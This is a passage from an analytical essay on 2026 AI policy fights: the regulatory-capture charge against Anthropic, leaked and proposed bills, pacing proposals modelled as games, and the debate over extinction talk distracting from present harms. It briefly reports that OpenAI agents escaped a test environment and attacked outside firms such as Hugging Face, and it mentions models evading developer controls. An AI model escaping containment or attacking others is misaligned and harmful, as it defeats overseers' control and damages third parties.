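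- In July 2026, Sacks turned to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he argued that labelling Chinese open models as stolen property would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source development. He named two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on a Chinese model called Kimi K2.5.
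- In August 2026, he objected to any regulatory agency for AI, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for approval while China adopted no such constraints.
- On September 14, 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reported his argument that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down.
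- On November 30, 2026, besides complaining about the fixed costs of Amodei's new plan, he objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the number of calculations used to train a model, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Leading models use about 100 times as many.

Other writers support parts of this case from different political positions. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs to keep an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants strict rules and calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but fears capture and does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

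Kahn responds to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, all of which must follow safety and labor rules. He concedes that large chains probably comply more cheaply, but says the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is a fair reply to the idea that regulation always destroys competition. It is less helpful for judging a particular AI bill, because auditing an advanced model costs far more than inspecting a kitchen.

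### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. Stigler had this kind of rule in mind, and Altman's request did much to popularize the capture charge. AI companies' responses to actual bills have been more mixed.

| Measure | In favor | Against | Developers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Ng | Mainly those whose models cost over $100 million to train |
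| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws (Senate removed it July 2025) | Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic | Would have spared developers of every size |
| California's SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Anthropic | Two technology trade groups; OpenAI wanted other rules to count instead | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for companies above $500 million in revenue |
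| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time of signing | Andreessen Horowitz | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue in the final version |
| Original FRONTIER Act in Congress (July 2026) | Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors | A safety group thought an earlier draft too weak | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with outside audits for the very largest developers |
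| Anthropic's draft federal bill (leaked October 2026) | Anthropic | Safety advocates | Uses a line of 10²⁵ operations and a test of $500 million in revenue |
| Amodei's outline for a law (November 2026) | Anthropic | Sacks | Companies at or near the frontier |

If the largest companies wanted regulation to keep others out, they had reason to support SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. The capture charge holds that such rules favor the largest companies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

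Anthropic comes closest to the pattern Sacks describes, since it has supported several of these measures. But the state laws it supported mainly burden companies its own size. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors. When New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act, Clark worried publicly that it might endanger smaller companies, though the bill's sponsor denied that it would.

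A hypothetical example shows how much the exemption matters. Suppose safety plans, audits and reports cost any covered developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to Kahn.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.03% of revenue | 0.03% of revenue |
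| Challenger just above the line | About $500 million | 4% of revenue | 4% of revenue |
| Startup | $20 million | 100% of revenue | Nothing |

Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies when a rule covers everyone. A revenue exemption spares startups those costs, which then fall most heavily, relative to revenue, on a company just above the threshold. Such a company may be a more serious competitor to Anthropic than a startup. Legislators could prevent this by making the duties grow gradually with revenue.

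Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act tried something similar. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) adds that only the very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors.

A threshold based on computing power is harder to defend. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that Anthropic's draft set it at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, alongside the revenue test. If a developer must exceed both thresholds to have any duties, the lower computing threshold adds none for a small company. If computing power alone creates some duties, Sacks has a point about those. The rule would also need to specify whether a business that adapts an open model must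 count the computing power the original developer used, because many of the small custom models Sacks is worried about start as open models.

The low threshold also has a plausible safety reason. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize, leaving few safeguards. The clause could therefore appeal to both a Baptist and a bootlegger, and readers can't tell from its text alone whether it was written for safety or for commercial advantage.

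### Anthropic's draft bill

The leaked bill is better evidence about Anthropic's priorities than the company's public letters, because Anthropic circulated it confidentially. Politico published the bill on October 16, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who confirmed it and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic said it had advocated the underlying proposals since June.

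Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. TechSpot put the $1 billion threshold in its headline, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

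Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Any order would last 45 days, according to Rijo's headline.

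Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Some of its other provisions are stronger, and Hashim praises its rules on company security.

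Anthropic had seemed to want something much tougher than a department that has to win a court case before it can act. Earlier in 2026, Axios compared the proposals of three company heads and reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a model's release immediately, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal oversight, and Altman preferred an international forum.

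The draft is evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests affect what it asks for, but it doesn't fit Sacks's charge well. A company that wanted to use regulation against startups would ask for expensive audits and a powerful licensing agency, whereas Anthropic asked for cheap audits and a weak agency, which looks more like Carpenter's corrosive capture. Hashim thinks the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it, and quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's similar view that it feared enforcement against itself more than enforcement against everyone. This fear had some basis, since the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

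Safety advocates were more active than the passive Baptists of Andreessen's essay. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Anthropic's draft did not meet the first and third requests, and many advocates attacked it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes within days. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

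### Amodei's two essays and the pleas of November 30

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026, two weeks before the last known edit of the draft bill. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

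He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while keeping restrictions on the export of advanced chips.

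Amodei did not want to stop training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two of study would now be valuable. He added that coordinated pacing would let companies do this work without giving up their commercial advantage, which a critic could cite as evidence of a commercial motive.

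In the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was already winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. He added that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. He also objected to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors have serious government penalties behind them.

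The second essay, published on November 30, answers part of this objection. Amodei now asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's use in improving AI, and control over the pace of development. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the combination of testing and audits with control over pace as close to a license to train. A government agency could stop a company from training a model whose abilities had outrun its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Amodei also wanted federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, so that states could be stricter, and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

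These positions are much tougher on Anthropic than its October draft was. The change could mean that the draft never reflected Amodei's views, that criticism led the company to change its position, or that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections had made a weak federal law unlikely anyway. The final bill that Anthropic lobbies for will be better evidence than either document.

VandeHei and Allen reported the other companies' statements on December 2 under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" Altman and Greg Brockman wanted labs to prove their safeguards before passing each new level of intelligence. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". They agreed less than the headline suggests. Parekh points out that OpenAI's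 essay named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. That makes it hard to read the essay as a bid for protective regulation.

Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" meant in practice, so opponents would accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want. He thought supporters would also promise benefits that might never arrive. This vagueness is a serious problem for the capture charge, because a limit on computing power and a test of safeguards would affect different companies.

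### Whether a company needs permission to slow down

Sacks's September argument is his strongest. No law stops a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast from waiting to train its next model. If the company keeps racing while asking for legislation, critics may reasonably suspect that it wants the legislation for some other reason.

The usual reply is that a company that slowed down alone would only fall behind. The AI employees who signed the July letter cited "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers to a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

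Suppose two companies each choose whether to pace or race, with payoffs in points. Each cell shows company A's payoff first, then company B's.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each. Both would prefer the 3 points each they could have had by pacing together.

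A law could get both companies to pace by penalizing racing. With a penalty of 2 points, A would get 2 instead of 4 by racing while the other company paces, and −1 instead of 1 if both race. Pacing would then be better in both cases. A company in this position can honestly ask for a law while racing until it passes, much as a factory owner might support a pollution limit but refuse to install expensive filters before competitors have to.

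The companies could also try to agree among themselves not to race. If they expect to play many rounds, each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. Breaking it gains a company 1 point immediately and loses it 2 points in every later round, so the threat works as long as each company values a round at least a third as much as the one before. But each company must be able to see whether its competitor is racing, which is hard when training happens in secret. And a company that expects one breakthrough to end the contest has little reason to fear losses in later rounds.

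Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may be illegal. Companies may need something like permission after all, but only to act together. Critics are suspicious of this request too. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the demand, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Agreements on safety tests would be less risky for customers than agreements on release dates or prices.

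This reasoning depends on assumed payoffs. If cautious customers made pacing alone worth 2 points instead of 0, a company facing a racing competitor would do better to pace. Some evidence suggests that companies can tolerate at least short delays. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training such a model before using it to make future models more capable.

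Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. The company published other news at the same time, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they did not punish it severely. Six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted. He wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that waited a year might lose its customers and many of its researchers.

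The payoffs also leave out the catastrophe that the companies are warning about. Suppose it would cost each company 100 points, and that its probability is zero if both pace, 5% if one races and 5.5% if both do. The expected loss is then 5 points when one company races and 5.5 when both do. Subtracting these losses gives a different game:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −5, −1 |
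| **A races** | −1, −5 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If two AI companies take their own warnings seriously enough, each does better to slow down if the other slows down, and slightly better to race if the other races. Economists call this an assurance game, because each company will slow down if it can be sure that the other will. Proof that the other is slowing down, which embedded evaluators might supply, therefore matters more than punishment. Such companies would need less compulsion than the prisoner's dilemma implies. But each would still have a reason to keep racing while its competitors did, as long as it thought that stopping alone would barely reduce the danger.

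The meaning of the game depends on what the 4 points for racing alone represent. If they represent profit, the game describes self-interest, and a company that says it "cannot" slow down would mean that it doesn't want to give up the profit. Amodei offers another account, in which a leading company can pull its competitors toward safer practices and keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In that case the points represent influence over how AI turns out. A company would have to do almost the same things to earn the profit as to gain the influence, so outsiders can't tell from its racing which one it wants.

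Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, raises the possibility that slowing down would be good business, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a shared slowdown could increase profits by cutting every company's costs. The three arguments for pacing together would then also be partly commercial, and the companies would have selfish reasons both to want a law and to avoid acting first.

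Sacks's point therefore rebuts the claim that a company is unable to slow down. It does not show that a law is unnecessary, because voluntary delays may be too short, and companies that never agreed to delay can carry on. But an American law would not bind developers in China, whom Amodei and Sacks both worry about.

### Which rules would help the largest companies

A rule affects competition in the same way whether or not its supporters are sincere. Licenses or audits that apply to every developer would favor companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to obtain approval. A low limit on computing power would also favor them if small companies were not exempt. If the industry funded a standards body, as Hassabis proposed, the companies paying for it could gain influence over the tests that newcomers have to pass.

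Restrictions on open models would probably protect the largest sellers most directly. A business that can run a free model on its own computers has less reason to pay Anthropic or OpenAI. One safety argument for treating open models differently is that nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, and readers can check a bill's text to see whether it does.

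Overriding state laws helps large companies if the federal rule is weaker, because laws such as SB 53 apply mainly to them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early attempt to combine national rules with a temporary override. By December the political balance had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three new bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

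Several of Amodei's November proposals would mainly burden the leaders. Only a company that has advanced the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its new model to improve the next one, and its competitors could catch up in the meantime. Limits triggered by dangerous abilities would also apply to the most advanced models first. But once several companies had reached the limit, a challenger could no longer overtake the leader by building something more capable. A fixed cap on computing power might protect the leader sooner, by preventing a rich newcomer from outspending it.

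Of the three new bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing system that critics of regulatory capture fear, since developers of advanced models would need approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, giving the companies less opportunity to choose lenient auditors. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Large companies have the most to lose from such lawsuits because their models have the most users, but they can also survive a judgment that would bankrupt a startup.

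## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The bills AI companies have argued over mostly concern the most capable models and the worst harms they might cause. Critics concerned with present harms fear that legislators who spend their time on such bills will neglect people AI has already harmed. A company could gain from that neglect even if no law on catastrophe passed, so the distraction charge does not depend on the capture charge.

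Like the advertising charge, this one can be about motive or effect. Critics may mean that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms, or that the talk has that effect. A company might try to distract officials and fail, and a researcher who sincerely fears extinction might distract them by accident.

### What the critics say

The charge became well known through a dispute over the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written that paper, and they objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse".

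They complained that the letter ignored the harm AI companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic text and images were polluting public information, and a few people were accumulating power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems produce.

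Gebru and colleagues blamed the letter more on ideology than on greed, tracing it to longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Mitchell came closer to an argument about motives in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". FLI, the Future of Life Institute, published the letter, and Elon Musk's foundation was one of its major donors. Her remark identifies who gains, but it doesn't show that they wrote the letter for that reason.

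Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the research institute Gebru founded, make both claims in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna contrast this with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a video of a theft. Three years later the same kind of error led Detroit police to hold Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours while she was eight months pregnant.

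They call talk of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". A ruse requires an intent to deceive, but they also write that some people who sell AI seem to believe their own marketing, and that what matters is whether those people can sell it. The second position is easier to defend because it is about effect rather than intent.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender gave an example of how talk of extinction affects government. In the summer of 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden that they considered toothless and aimed at theoretical threats. The example is only partly convincing, because the companies also promised watermarks and research on bias and privacy.

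Ryan Calo, a law professor who thinks most signers of the 2023 extinction statement were sincere, gave a more careful account of the motive in Undark. He argued that reducing bias, surveillance and energy use takes staff and money, and predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but by 2026 people worried about catastrophe were asking for mandatory audits and for government power to block models, which would cost companies far more.

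### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Similarly, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to show that the companies' products were addictive.

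In his account, AI executives are doing something new by drawing attention to a much larger future harm instead of disputing the evidence of present harm. Even the nuclear industry, he notes, always played down the risk of catastrophe. The tobacco and AI industries supposedly share the aim of avoiding regulation of what they sell now, but they use opposite methods.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law that covers harms such as discrimination. The executives then did not pause. In 2021 the European Commission did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds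 that she pushed to weaken much of the act a few months later.

Each of these events has another plausible explanation. Companies may call for a pause and keep building because they fear their competitors, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, with duties for AI used in hiring and lending. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing those duties, nine months after the Paris summit had shifted the focus from safety to opportunity. If fear of extinction had weakened the act, the weakening should have come while that fear dominated governments' agendas.

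The tobacco case also rests on internal documents that recorded what executives planned. Nobody has published similar documents showing that AI companies planned a distraction. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies agreed on a secret plan, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim about effect from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

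1. Talk of extinction from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate discussions of policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
   - political leaders write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

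The conclusion follows from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute them. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, has an interest in the outcome because he works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the paper's arguments for themselves.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT explains both that growth and the fear of extinction. They see no evidence that the fear attracted the money. Someone who thinks it did could cite Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. But even if fear did attract investment, that would not necessarily take anything away from work on present harms.

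They attribute executives' prominence to the wealth and power executives already had. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, while playing down risks. The 2018 study of British news supports this explanation, since industry sources were already the most common in AI coverage five years before the extinction statement. A defender of the charge can reply that the statement still gave executives a new subject on which to claim special authority.

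The evidence that companies care about present harms is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. But a company may apologize for an embarrassing picture and still say little about how it obtained its data or treats its contractors. Swoboda and colleagues also mention a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, but a company could do that and still talk about extinction in public.

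On legislation, they point to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples refute the idea that politicians had stopped caring about present harms, but they are weaker evidence that politicians cared as much as they would have without the talk of extinction.

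Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always a fixed quantity, and that fear of extinction may get people to think about AI's other dangers. Calo had anticipated this argument. In theory people can attend to both extinction and present harms, he wrote, but money and attention are finite, and the 2023 statement asked governments to make extinction a "priority". Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

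A warning about extinction may distract from present harms even if coverage of those harms grows. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 90 of them about present harms. After a famous warning about extinction they publish 600, of which 500 are about present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown more than fivefold, though its share has fallen from 90% to 83%. The warning distracted from present harms if editors would otherwise have used the space taken by the other 100 articles for more stories about those harms, but not if they would have used it for an unrelated subject such as sport.

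The charge also appeals to people with a commercial interest in it. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who said that current problems deserve full attention. Meta was releasing open models, and rules meant to prevent catastrophe could have restricted them. That is a reason to give Clegg's view less weight, but not Gebru's or Bender's, since they want stricter rules for companies like Meta.

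### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individuals from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

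Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Afterwards, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

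| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
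| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate risks were increases, the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts, though only one of the six was statistically significant. The seventh was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment.

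That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It may show real distraction, or people who had just read about extinction may have found job losses small by comparison without caring less about them. The third experiment found no drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of more than a fifth of a point unlikely. The experiment wasn't an exact repetition, because participants now rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

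In the third experiment, people in every group rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false.

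The experiments can't support that much. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the charge is about years of coverage. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treat the effects on public agendas, funding and regulation as unresolved.

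### Summits, laws, newspapers and grants

The 2023 AI Safety Summit in England is the best example of distraction at this level. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) found a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discussed.

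Yet when governments lost interest in safety, they did not turn to present harms instead. At the Paris summit in 2025, JD Vance wanted to talk about opportunity. A ban on enforcing state AI laws, proposed that year, threatened rules on present harms too. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe more than most companies, opposed the ban.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used an AI model to classify the risks covered in 684 American federal laws, bills, orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

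| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

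Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals. But officials have paid little attention to work and concentrated power, two of the subjects Gebru and colleagues raised in 2023. Fear of rogue AI probably didn't cause this neglect, since so few documents mention rogue AI. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions about who gains and who loses are hard to agree on. A critic could answer that "dangerous capabilities", a risk that appears in more documents than discrimination, also belongs under catastrophe. The totals also count a minor bill the same as a major executive order, and they don't show what changed after 2023.

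Extinction takes up little space in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks made up about 3.5% of these. Even if each mention of existential risk had displaced a mention of another harm, removing them all would have increased mentions of other harms by less than 4%. The researchers could not collect most articles, often because of paywalls, and a count of mentions doesn't show which stories reached the front page.

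Grants for work on present harms do not show a loss either. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant to the league had been $570,000 over five years. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related public interests. However, these foundations may never have considered paying for research on extinction, so their grants are weak evidence of how talk of extinction affects government research budgets or the careers that young researchers choose.

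### The opposite complaint

People who fear extinction complain in turn that talk of present harms crowds out catastrophic risk. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For example, a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

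The principle can't be applied without a probability, and Bender and Hanna think estimates of p(doom) come from fantasy instead of data. They would object to an estimate of 0.1% as much as to one of 10%. But a lack of data does not make the probability zero, so they also need an argument that AI will not become powerful enough to cause extinction, and the dispute about distraction then becomes one about how powerful AI will become.

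The closest thing to evidence for this complaint is that in 2024 Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. But one of his reasons for the veto was the burden on California's AI companies, which is unrelated to present harms, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also addresses catastrophic risk.

Efforts to prevent extinction and efforts to address present harms can also help each other. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure and that nearer harms, such as job losses, worry people more. In September 2026, safety and consumer groups asked the Senate for independent audits, which could check a model for discrimination as well as for dangerous abilities.

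## Who pays for reassurance and who pays for alarm

Most of the foundations, chip makers and investors in this debate do not build the most capable AI models, but their opponents attribute their opinions to money too. The fairest way to compare these explanations is to ask the same questions about everyone: who paid whom, how much, on what terms, and whether the recipient's opinion changed afterwards.

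### Chip makers and investors

The argument against people who play down AI's dangers has three steps. Slower AI development would reduce chip sales and the value of AI startups. Public fear makes laws that slow AI down more likely. Chip makers and investors therefore deny that there is much to fear. The first two steps are plausible for Nvidia. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observes that the more AI grows and the fewer restrictions it faces, the more chips Huang can sell.

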